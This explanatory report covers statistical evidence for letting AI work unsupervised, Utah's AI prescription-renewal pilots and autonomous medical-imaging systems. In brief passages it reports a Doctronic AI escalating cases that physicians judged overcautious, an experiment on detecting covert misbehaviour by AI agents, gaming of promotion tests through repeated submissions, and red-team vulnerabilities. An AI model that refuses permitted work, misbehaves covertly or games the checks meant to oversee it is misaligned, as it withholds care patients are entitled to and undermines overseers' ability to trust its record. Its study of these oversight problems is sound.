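Once an AI is working unsupervised, people often review only a sample of its decisions. Suppose each decision independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, and reviewers recognise every harmful decision they read. If they read all of the next 1,000 decisions, their chance of finding at least one harmful decision is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. In the other 37% of cases, there are none to find. If they read a random 10%, the chance falls to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%.

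If one decision in 1,000 were harmful, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 decisions for a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful one. At a sampling rate of 10%, the AI would have made 30,000 decisions by then. About 30 of these would have been harmful, and 27 of those would be in files that nobody had opened. Random sampling is much better at finding common errors. If 5% of decisions were wrong, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one error.

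Reviewers are more likely to find harmful decisions if they know which cases are risky. If all the harmful decisions concern the fifth of patients who take several medicines, concentrating the same 100 reviews on those patients raises the chance of finding one from 10% to 39%. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes an experiment in which targeted review improved the detection of covert misbehaviour by AI agents by about 15% over blanket oversight, at the same rate of false alarms. But a targeted sample doesn't directly show how often the AI errs overall, and it will miss dangers that nobody suspected. A scheme therefore also needs some random reviews.

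### When the cases are related or unlike

All these calculations assume that each case is a separate draw from the same population. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for bounding the failure rate of automated control policies, meets this assumption by resetting a simulator before every trial so that nothing carries over, but a hospital can't do this with its patients.

Suppose that 250 clean cases come from 25 clinics, ten from each, and that the AI gets all of a clinic's cases right or all of them wrong, depending entirely on how the clinic writes its records. The reviewers have then seen 25 independent results, and the upper bound for new clinics is 11% instead of 1.2%. Real correlations are rarely this strong, but they are why Taneja and Weber treat their own numbers as minimums. Assessors who can't assume independence can use conservative Bayesian inference, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability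 using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) does. They state only the beliefs they can justify, then adopt the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with those beliefs and the test results.

The mix of cases may also change. Imagine an AI that fails on 0.5% of simple cases and 10% of complicated ones. During validation, 5% of its cases are complicated, and it fails about 1% of the time overall. After it moves to unsupervised work, the service becomes popular with sicker patients, and the complicated share rises to 30%. The AI now fails in 3.4% of cases, although nothing about it has changed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which develops statistical guarantees for AI agents, warns that such guarantees depend on assumptions that audits do not test, including that results carry over to new conditions.

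Keeping a separate count for each kind of case shows how little evidence there may be for some of them. If 5% of 250 cases are complicated, reviewers have seen only 12 or 13 of them, and even a perfect score on those cannot rule out a 20% failure rate.

Failures also differ in how much harm they do. An agreement rate gives the same weight to a dispute over a 60-day or 90-day supply as to a dangerous dose. *R-BED* multiplies three quantities to get an expected loss:

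expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average severity of the harm

In one fictional example, an agent fails in 4% of sessions, 80% of the failures cause harm, and the average harm is 60 units, so the expected loss is 1.92 units per session. The operator then adds an independent check on a server that blocks most of the damage. The agent still fails in 4% of sessions, but only 1% of those failures cause harm. The expected loss falls to 0.028 units, even though the average harm is slightly larger. Two AIs with the same agreement rate can therefore warrant very different amounts of freedom.

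A separate rule for the most serious errors, like the acne pilot's rule on immediate stops, provides little assurance if few relevant cases come up. If reviewers saw only ten, an AI that caught all ten might still miss a quarter of such cases in future.

### Checking until the AI passes

A 95% bound applies only if someone examines the record once, at a point chosen in advance. But companies have a strong incentive to check more often and to apply to move to unsupervised work as soon as the figures are good enough.

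In the customer-reply example, suppose the AI has a true correction rate of 8%, twice the limit, and never improves. At any single check, it has about a 19% chance of meeting both correction-rate conditions by luck. If the firm checks after every window, the AI has about a 91% chance of meeting them at least once in ten checks. Only the quality scorer and the manager could then keep it from moving to unsupervised work.

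Taneja and Weber's rule has a similar weakness, because its 95% confidence holds for one attempt and not for an unlimited series of them. A rejection resets the count to zero and the agent starts again, so an agent that fails 5% of the time will eventually graduate if people keep reviewing it. It will need 392 reviews on average to reach 59 approvals in a row, which Taneja and Weber rightly present as a burden on reviewers' time. They do point out a related problem with many skills. If each skill graduates at 95% confidence, an organisation with 100 of them should expect about five to graduate wrongly.

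One solution is to fix the number of checks in advance. Another is a sequential test, which allows repeated looks at the results but requires stronger evidence at each look. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test for robots that needs up to 32% fewer trials without making more errors, because it can stop early when the answer is clear.

Reusing test cases causes a subtler version of the problem. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that someone who submits one version after another can obtain a false promotion even if they learn only whether each version passed. The pattern of passes gradually reveals what the test happens to favour. Using fresh cases for the final decision would prevent this.

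### Fallible reviewers and new versions

The counts so far include only failures that reviewers noticed. If reviewers notice only half of all failures, a clean record of 250 cases gives an upper bound of 2.4% on the failure rate instead of 1.2%. Physicians also sometimes reject good decisions, which makes the AI look worse than it is.

A supervised service may have a good safety record because physicians kept stopping the AI's bad decisions, so the record is little help in predicting what would happen once graduation removes those physicians. Taneja and Weber note that in such a case "a clean run is evidence about the reviewer, not about the agent", and they know of no way to solve the problem from the approval record alone. To learn how the AI would do by itself, reviewers have to record its original decisions and judge them separately from the patient's eventual outcome.

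People running a scheme can at least test its reviewers. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may only mean that the reviewer has stopped looking, and they recommend occasionally planting known errors. The rule of three applies here too. A reviewer who catches all of 20 planted errors may still miss up to 14% of errors like them. *Making Agents More Consistent* proposes recording how long each reviewer takes and how often they reject something or open the supporting evidence. Jarmak's explanation for shallow review is that if reading a change properly takes far more effort than clicking "approve", even a conscientious reviewer will tend to skim. On that view, making errors easier to check would help more than telling reviewers to concentrate.

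A harder question is how much of the old version's record still counts after an update. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent that has changed should not carry out consequential actions under its predecessor's authorisation. Applied to a count of cases, this rule would restart the count at zero after each update. If reviewers checked 100 cases a month and the developer updated the model monthly, no version would ever have more than 100 clean cases. The upper bound could then never fall below about 3%, and no version could reach a threshold of 250.

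Carrying the whole record over is no better, since it assumes that the update changed nothing that matters. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes intermediate methods, which let an assessor use an older system's record when there is evidence that its replacement is an improvement. The easiest way to get that evidence is to run the new version on recorded cases. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for agents that write software, would automatically demote an agent if such a rerun showed that a model upgrade had pushed a quality measure past its limit.

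Reruns work well when the input is fixed, as with a scan or a piece of code, but less well for conversations. A new version of a prescribing AI may ask the patient a question that the old one didn't, and the old record doesn't contain her answer. The developer could keep the validated version in service while the new one builds its own record, in shadow mode for tasks with fixed inputs or under prior review for conversations. This takes time, which gives developers a reason to update less often.

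### Criteria in medicine, laboratories and crisis mapping

Three other frameworks published in 2026 also require an AI to earn its autonomy in stages. Their stages are broadly similar, but they give very few numbers.

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) describes three levels of AI involvement in medicine. The AI first only flags problems, then makes recommendations that a clinician reviews, and finally takes a limited direct part in clearly defined tasks. The paper lists 16 measures of trustworthiness, including the override rate (the share of outputs that a human reviewer changes) and calibration error (the gap between the AI's stated confidence and how often it is right). It leaves the acceptable values for these measures to later research.

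*Safe-SDL* (2026) covers laboratories where an AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. It is the only one of the three papers to give a number of cases. It requires an incident-free record of "typically hundreds of successful operations" before a system moves from constant human monitoring to acting alone within strict limits. The paper doesn't state what failure rate this record should rule out. By the rule of three, 300 clean operations rule out a rate above 1%. At that rate, a laboratory running 100 operations a day could still average one incident a day.

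That would be tolerable for a spilled sample but not for an explosion. Besides the count, *Safe-SDL* uses a separate safety layer that simulates each command before the robots carry it out. In one example, the AI plans to add a catalyst all at once, the simulation predicts that the temperature would quickly reach a dangerous level, and the layer blocks the command until the AI plans a slower addition. Like the server check in *R-BED*, such a layer makes each error less likely to do harm, so fewer supervised cases may be enough.

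*Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) proposes five stages for AI that maps floods and other disasters from satellite images: benchmark tests, a replay of past emergencies, shadow mode during live ones, supervised operation within the normal quality checks, and finally independence for low-consequence tasks such as screening out cloudy images. The replay stage is attractive because archives hold the original request, the images then available and the map that analysts delivered, so the AI can be tested on a real emergency without endangering anyone.

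Angelidis and colleagues say their protocol "fixes the structure, not the numbers", but they do recommend running each benchmark task five times and measuring how often all five answers are right. This standard is demanding, because an AI that is right 90% of the time gets all five independent runs right only 59% of the time. Of the twelve published benchmark studies they examined, only one had repeated its runs and none had measured calibration, so they conclude that current evidence justifies only assistive roles.

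| Framework | Evidence for acting alone | Numbers given | Demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Apprentice | Falling and low correction rate, good quality scores, human authorisation | Comparison with three windows earlier; no limits | Automatic, if corrections or unfamiliar inputs exceed a limit |
| Clinical AI | Convincing evidence of safe and stable behaviour | None | No rule given |
| Self-driving laboratories | Incident-free operation | "Typically hundreds" of operations; no failure rate | Automatic after an incident or a breach of the limits |
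| Crisis mapping | Success at four earlier stages | Five runs per benchmark task; no pass mark | On failing a stage; for independent tasks, on any drift |

It is reasonable to let users set the thresholds. A wrong flood map may send rescuers to the wrong village, while a badly screened cloud image wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, and the emergency service can judge better than a researcher how much of either it can accept. But an organisation may choose its threshold after seeing the results. A framework could prevent this by requiring users to write down, before the first supervised case, the failure rate they will accept. The formula would then give them the minimum number of cases.

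## Prescriptions in Utah

Utah's agreement with Doctronic sets how many patients the AI must serve under prior review, but not how often physicians must agree with the AI. State officials have to decide whether its record is good enough. The agreement, the first results and much of the argument about them are public, so outsiders can follow this decision more closely than most.

### What Utah agreed not to enforce

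In Utah, only a licensed professional may authorise a prescription renewal. An AI that did so would be practising without a licence, so Doctronic needed an exemption. It got one through a regulatory sandbox, a programme that lets a company try a product while the state suspends rules that would otherwise block it. Under Utah law, such an exemption takes the form of a "regulatory mitigation agreement". The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, negotiates these agreements, but the agency that enforces the rule must also sign them. For medicine, this is usually the Division of Professional Licensing.

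The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* is the final contract despite its title, and all three parties signed it in October 2025. For 12 months, the Division would not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the AI renewed prescriptions within the agreed terms. It also would not discipline a Doctronic clinician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal if the clinician had no direct contact with the patient. Other laws stayed in force, and patients harmed by the AI could still sue.

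The Division's promise not to discipline physicians for lending their names to refills matters most once the AI works alone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy writes in its FAQ that every refill carries a licensed physician's name, so "there is an accountable practitioner behind every order". During prior review, a physician at least reads the case, but after that stage the named physician may never see it. Given the Division's promise, accountability would then rest mainly on lawsuits and the company's insurance.

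### From pill bottle to pharmacy

Before the AI discusses a prescription, Doctronic must tell the patient that she is using generative AI, how the company will use her data and how she can complain to the state. Under the agreement, an outside service that meets a federal standard then checks her identity, which also stops one person from opening several accounts to collect extra refills. If the AI can't read the label on her pill bottle or match the name, she gets an email address for technical support, not a referral to a doctor. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a physician licensed in Utah takes over the case. Before the request goes to the pharmacy, the AI must also ask health questions, including about supplements, allergies and recent laboratory tests.

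The company charges $4 for this, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. A patient can renew each drug only a limited number of times before she has to see a clinician in person or by video.

The first three steps establish who the patient is and that somebody once prescribed the drug. Her own answers in the fourth step almost entirely determine whether she should still be taking it.

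### What the AI must do to leave phase one

Doctronic's proposal forms part of the agreement, as Schedule B, and part 3C of it sets out the phases.

| Phase | Cases | Physician review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | How often the AI approves requests, how often physicians agree, and technical success |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
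| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

Published accounts disagree about what the number 250 refers to. Healthesystems describes phase one as the first 250 patients, while Becker's gives 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The signed agreement specifies patients. Becker's figure matches the office's later rule, which requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines.

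The change could make phase one much longer. The agreement sorts its drugs under at least nine headings, such as cardiovascular, metabolic and mental health. If these are the groups, the whole list would need at least 2,250 prescriptions. Even so, a group's record may come mostly from its most common drug. Aspirin and apixaban, a powerful anticoagulant, share a heading, so 250 aspirin renewals could move apixaban into phase two with hardly any evidence specific to it.

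A second conflict concerns phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in that phase, but the agreement requires physicians to read every renewal for the 1,000 patients. The office's published list of contract changes does not relax this requirement, and a state letter from April 2026 also places random sampling in phase three. The 10% figure probably comes from phase three.

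The number of cases is the only definite threshold in Doctronic's contract. Part 3C lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no required rate, although the office writes in its FAQ that a clinical AI ordinarily has to meet "a numeric agreement rate" before it moves to lighter monitoring.

The office itself has to approve the move to phase two. Because there is no pass mark, the office can consider how serious the disagreements were, which a single percentage would not show. Officials can also decide what is good enough after they have seen the results.

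### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. A physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a new laboratory result, about the rest. A second physician then reviewed those cases. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate.

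Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but does not give the number of cases. The table converts the percentages into counts for a hypothetical 1,000 requests. It includes the 28% of requests that the AI escalated, and physicians thought 31% of those escalations were overcautious.

| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but the second accepted the renewal | 43 |
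| Neither physician accepted the renewal as it stood | 22 |
| AI escalated, and the physician agreed | 193 |
| AI escalated, and the physician thought it overcautious | 87 |

The 97% figure is higher than the 91% partly because the company sought second opinions only on disputed cases, which can only raise the agreement rate. If a second physician had also read the 655 accepted renewals, and a renewal had counted only when both physicians approved, the rate would have been at most 91%.

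The choice between these figures could decide whether an AI moves to unsupervised work. At 97%, Doctronic's AI would pass the 95% threshold in Utah's acne pilot, but at 91% it would fail. A scheme that sets a required agreement rate therefore also has to specify whose agreement counts and what happens after a dispute.

State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, 91% may be close to the best result any system could get from these reviewers. But a fair test of this claim needs pairs of physicians judging the same ordinary cases. Second opinions on disputed cases alone are a poor substitute, because physicians are most likely to differ on those cases.

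Reviewers judged only whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered, so a case could still count as agreement if the AI had missed that the patient regularly took ibuprofen. The 9% of renewals for which the first physician asked for more information may be the most useful part of the results, since they show where a doctor found the AI's history too incomplete to act on.

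Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overcautious escalations. Approving all 87 of them would raise the AI's approval rate from 72% to about 81%, but a looser threshold might also let through some of the 193 cases that physicians wanted to see. The state's results describe the AI before any such change, so they can't show whether this would happen. According to TechTarget, the office wrote in its data sheet that "we aren't rushing" to reduce overcaution.

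### Reviewers who work for the company

The physicians who reviewed the AI's decisions work for Doctronic, which profits if the AI moves to unsupervised work. Every renewal they reject makes the AI's record look worse. Doctronic also chooses the reviewers, and a physician who thinks an AI should not renew prescriptions at all is unlikely to take the job.

The reviewing physicians did reject some of the AI's work, and a physician who approves a dangerous renewal risks a lawsuit. There is no evidence that the figures are wrong. But the results can't show that physicians with no stake in the company would agree with the AI as often. They also can't show how many mistakes the reviewers missed, because each reviewer knew the AI's recommendation before forming an opinion.

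Outside physicians could help on both points. They could take a random sample of cases, including some that company reviewers had accepted, and decide each one without seeing the AI's decision. They could also interview some of these patients again to find out what the AI had not asked. This would be slower and more expensive than checking the company's spreadsheets, but it would test the judgements in these cases as well as the arithmetic.

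The office has begun an independent review. Its presentation to the board lists "third-party validation of reported data", which might mean either kind of check. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without "clear, independently validated evidence" that they are safe and effective. Checking only that Doctronic counted correctly wouldn't meet that standard.

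### Incidents and attacks

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic had also used a published scale to rate the risk of each case in which its physicians disagreed with the AI, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate".

Because a physician had approved every renewal, this good record reflects the work of both the AI and its physicians. Some harms would also go uncounted. A patient whose kidneys slowly get worse may never connect this with a renewal, or may tell a different doctor, so Doctronic would have nothing to report.

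An outside red team, a group that tries to make a system misbehave, found "potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage". The office concluded that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the AI from dispensing controlled substances. The conclusion about typical users is reassuring for patients who answer honestly, but it doesn't cover people who lie to get a drug. Prior review offers limited protection against them because the physician reads the same false answers as the AI.

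People also misuse drugs that are not controlled substances. The original list included a headache medicine containing butalbital, a sedative that can cause dependence. The office later removed the medicine and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats.

### The licensing board asks for a suspension

The Utah Medical Board learned of the agreement only after the service had gone live. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that nobody had consulted the board and said it was "imperative" for people with medical backgrounds to review such schemes before they started.

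The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the two agencies replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the office had adopted many of their suggestions. They also noted that the board's role was advisory and scolded its members for acting outside a public meeting. They mainly argued that the programme was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a physician was reading every renewal.

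That argument is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it stops applying once the AI moves to phase two, so it does not answer the board's main concern. The board believes that each renewal needs a fresh clinical judgement. If the board is right, the move to phase two is the dangerous step, and the only promise in the reply was that the AI would first have to demonstrate "consistent safety". Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made the same point in a letter in May, warning that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

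The board did gain influence. The state invited it to look at agreement rates and escalations as data came in, and to comment on future proposals. The board and the office have since set up a joint working group that discusses new pilots before approval. It can advise against a graduation but can't veto one.

### What a pharmacy record leaves out

Critics also objected that Doctronic's AI did not see patients' medical records. Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed, but a full medical record may also contain laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes from a hospital stay. A hospital might have stopped a drug last month, for instance, while the old prescription still looked active.

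In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, the office considered three options:

- **Option A:** The AI may renew a prescription only if it can retrieve the patient's record or she agrees to a free video appointment.
- **Option B:** Doctronic must recommend both on her first or second visit. If she declines, it records her reason and may carry on.
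- **Option C:** Nothing changes.

The office recommended option B, arguing that many renewals already happen without a full record. Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount they last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for people they have never met, and in busy practices a covering clinician may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at each. Option A would also exclude some of the patients who might benefit most. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider.

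The office acknowledges the weakness of this comparison in its memorandum. A pharmacist often knows the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient, but Doctronic's AI can do neither. The office also concedes that a patient's history matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

The office's case for B relies partly on the claim that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. The memorandum mentions kidney tests for patients on metformin, and doctors normally adjust levothyroxine according to thyroid tests. The office also argues, correctly, that a physician reads every renewal in phase one, but a record would be most valuable after that review ends. A recent kidney test might reveal a problem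 for the patient who takes ibuprofen with her lisinopril, even if she never mentioned the painkiller.

The memorandum's rules for particular drugs would do more to prevent harm. Before renewing an anticoagulant such as apixaban, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, planned procedures and newly started painkillers such as ibuprofen. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician after about 90 days. Chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would require a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill. The AI could not renew short courses of steroids.

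These rules narrow the AI's scope drug by drug, which makes sense because 250 reviewed cases may include only a few patients on apixaban. The office has removed flecainide, as the memorandum proposed, and told the board that it had clarified the process for certain other drugs. The office's public list of contract changes does not include the new rules.

### Liability and widening scope

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, had raised several of these problems before the board did. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she wrote that the pilot deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand" because many patients struggle to see a doctor, renewals by email give doctors unpaid work, and many long-term prescriptions hardly change. She objected mainly to how the state had set up the pilot, with little evidence of the AI's performance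 before launch and no plan for an independent evaluation or for publishing the company's findings.

The state has since published results and begun an outside review, and it lists Mello among its advisers. Her criticism of liability also had some effect. The agreement preserves a patient's right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied any doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200.

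In its May memorandum, the office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. It later told the board that the terms had changed to clarify liability. Companies in the programme may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must either carry insurance against malpractice by the AI or be able to pay claims themselves. Someone would therefore probably be able to pay an injured patient. It is less clear how a court would decide whether an AI had been careless.

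Mello also warned that automatic renewals could lead patients to miss a useful appointment. Doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring patients in and check on other problems. Doctronic's limit on consecutive renewals partly addresses this, but how much it helps depends on how many renewals it allows for each drug.

Her other concern was scope creep, in which a vendor may substantially change an AI after an institution has accepted it, without facing the same scrutiny as at the start. The Utah agreement controls some kinds of change better than others. Doctronic can't add a drug without the state office's written approval. Matt Pavelle, its other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that he hoped to include injectable drugs such as GLP-1s, which treat diabetes and obesity, once the system had proved safe.

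Schedule B describes how Doctronic will feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, but nothing in part 3C restarts the count of cases after an update. The company could loosen the AI's threshold for escalation after 200 reviewed prescriptions and need only 50 more to reach the required 250. The office could still refuse to let the company advance.

### The later pilots

The state's own programme has also expanded quickly. When the office presented to the board, it had about 40 new proposals to evaluate. It has approved four more pilots, with rules that are stricter than Doctronic's in several respects.

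Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reported the agreement in early April. The AI may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and it must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or signs of mania. The phases resemble Doctronic's, but the Utah Department of Commerce gives a pass mark for each. Physicians review the first 250 decisions beforehand and must agree with more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree with more than 99%.

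This allows at most 4 disagreements in the first phase and 9 in the second. If first reviewers disagreed with Legion's AI as often as they did with Doctronic's, they would object to about 22 of the first 250. Raising the standard in the second phase is sensible, since by then a physician finds a mistake only after the pharmacy has received the prescription.

Nolla Health's AI goes further than either, because it diagnoses acne and starts treatment. The patient scans her face with an app and fills in a medical history. The AI scores the severity of the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. HealthDay reports that a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews prescriptions weekly, after they have gone out. From then on, a physician checks at least 10% each month.

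The acne AI has a harder task but needs fewer supervised cases and a lower agreement rate, on the grounds that its mistakes should do less harm. The most common side effects of the treatments it prescribes are redness, dryness and peeling. It is not allowed to prescribe pills, and it must stop if the patient has severe acne, is pregnant or is under 18. It presumably has to rely on patients to report a pregnancy.

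The office describes a stricter first stage than HealthDay does. According to its FAQ, two independent physicians must approve each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. Doctronic counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians accepts it, so the acne pilot's rule is stricter when the physicians disagree. A company must also show the 95% agreement and the clean record on hard stops over "hundreds of cases" before it may apply to advance. The first 100 patients would not provide that many cases unless they each received several prescriptions.

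Nolla also has the clearest rule in Utah for returning an AI to supervised work. After a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, stop the AI from acting alone and return to physician review of every case. A gradual fall in agreement between the AI and physicians wouldn't trigger this rule, so somebody still has to watch the monthly figures. Doctronic's signed agreement has no such rule. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office can ask for a plan, and it can cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate.

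The same demotion rule applies to Expect Fitness, which offers virtual pelvic floor therapy to women with incontinence, pelvic pain or problems after childbirth. Its AI may assess symptoms and guide exercises. August AI, like Doctronic, handles refills for people with chronic conditions. Both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, even after reaching a certain number of cases.

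The state has also tried to make the evidence more independent. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported that Utah was bringing in outside evaluators along with the October pilots. Evaluators approved by the office will vet new proposals. Auditing firms and academic health organisations will read anonymised records of the AI's decisions and test its safeguards. Nolla was the first company to meet the licensing board before winning approval. The board chose the physician who oversees the company's reviews, and that physician, unlike Doctronic's reviewers, has no obvious reason to want the AI to move to unsupervised work.

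### Status in December 2026

There is no public sign that Doctronic has left phase one. It was still in that phase seven months after launch, when Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that there were "doctors in the loop". As far as the public record shows, a physician has approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, although news coverage has often described the service as autonomous.

It is also uncertain whether the pilot is still running. Its 12 months ended in October 2026. Doctronic could ask for an extension, and the office had to answer any request before the agreement expired, but neither has announced one. In November the office's FAQ still listed Doctronic among its refill pilots, gave October 2026 as the end date and described any continuation as the office's decision. Without an extension, the AI may no longer authorise renewals.

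| Pilot | Task | Condition for leaving prior review | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewing about 190 common drugs | 250 prescriptions per group of medicines and the office's approval; no set agreement rate | Phase one when last reported; no announced extension |
| Legion Health | Renewing some psychiatric drugs | 250 requests with more than 98% agreement | Approved by April 2026; no reported move beyond prior review |
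| Nolla Health | Diagnosing acne and prescribing creams and gels | 100 patients, at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | Open to patients since 5 October; no reported move beyond prior review |
| August AI | Refilling drugs for chronic conditions | Written approval | Approved in October; no reported reduction in oversight |
| Expect Fitness | Pelvic floor therapy | Written approval | Approved in October; no reported reduction in oversight |

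Nolla may be the first to test these rules in full. HealthDay reports that it needs only 100 patients to complete its first stage. Its pilot runs until October 2027 and could be extended by two years.

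## Medical images read without a doctor

In Utah, reviewers judge the AI mostly by whether a physician agrees with it. Medical images often allow a better test, because a biopsy or a more detailed scan can show which of the two was right. Three imaging systems have been allowed to work without a doctor reading every image, and each took a different route. IDx-DR, which looks for eye disease in people with diabetes, went into service after a separate trial. DERM, which assesses moles and other skin lesions, first worked in English hospitals with a dermatologist checking its proposed discharges. ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays that show nothing wrong, starts work at each hospital after a new validation there.

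All three leave suspicious findings to a specialist. A false alarm means an extra appointment and some worry for the patient, but a person looks at the case before anybody treats it. If the AI finds nothing, the patient may go home without a person checking the image. Missed disease is therefore the main danger, and it is also the hardest error to discover, because a patient who has been told nothing was found has little reason to come back.

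### A trial for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Doctors can treat it best if they find it early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes get the eye examinations they should. IDx-DR lets patients have the examination at the primary care clinic, where they already go.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a study that enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at ten US primary care sites between January and July 2017. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye completed a four-hour course, then took two pictures of each eye. The AI checked within seconds whether the pictures were good enough. If they were, it reported whether the patient had more than mild disease.

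A certified photographer then photographed the same eyes with a different camera, in stereo and over more than twice the area. The photographer also took a cross-sectional scan, which can reveal swelling that doesn't show in a flat picture. Three experts at a Wisconsin reading centre that often grades images for drug trials graded each set of photographs without knowing the AI's answer, and the majority decided the final grade.

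IDx, the company behind the AI, paid for the trial but had no access to the software while the trial ran. An outside firm locked the AI beforehand and held the results in escrow, and nobody analysed them early. IDx therefore couldn't improve the AI halfway through or end the trial when the results looked good.

The experts and the AI both produced a usable result for 819 people.

| | Experts found more than mild disease | Experts did not |
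|---|---|---|
| AI reported disease | 173 | 65 |
| AI reported none | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. The trial had preset targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. After statistical adjustment, the AI reached 87.2% and 90.7%. The sensitivity result does not rule out a true value below the target, because its 95% interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. However, to succeed, the trial only had to show that sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%, and both results were comfortably above those thresholds.

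The AI missed 25 people with disease, about one in eight. Judging by the photographs, only one of them had disease that threatened their sight. The AI flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. Those studies involved other patients, so the comparison is only rough.

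The cross-sectional scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people. Expert readers had seen it in the photographs of only 6 of them. The AI flagged 16, though it may have been responding to other damage in the same eyes. A trial that compared the AI only with doctors looking at photographs would have counted the other 13 people as having no swelling, and Utah's reviews have the same weakness.

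Abràmoff and colleagues also reported missing results. Forty people had no complete expert grading. Assuming the AI was wrong about all of them lowers its sensitivity to 80.7%, still above the 75% minimum. The AI never got a usable picture for another 33 people, ten of whom had the disease. A clinic should therefore refer patients without usable pictures rather than assume they are healthy.

An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on laboratory images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the stricter reference standard and partly to clinic staff taking worse pictures than an experienced photographer would. Both are good reasons to test an AI where it will be used, whether in a trial or in ordinary service.

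### After the 2018 authorisation

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 for people aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It was the first AI in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. It worked unsupervised from the start of ordinary service, and the trial took the place of a supervised period.

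Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells it as LumineticsCore and reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used it, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. The company also accepts liability by contract, which the review calls exceptional. This partly answers the question of who is liable, which remains a problem for proposals to license clinical AI.

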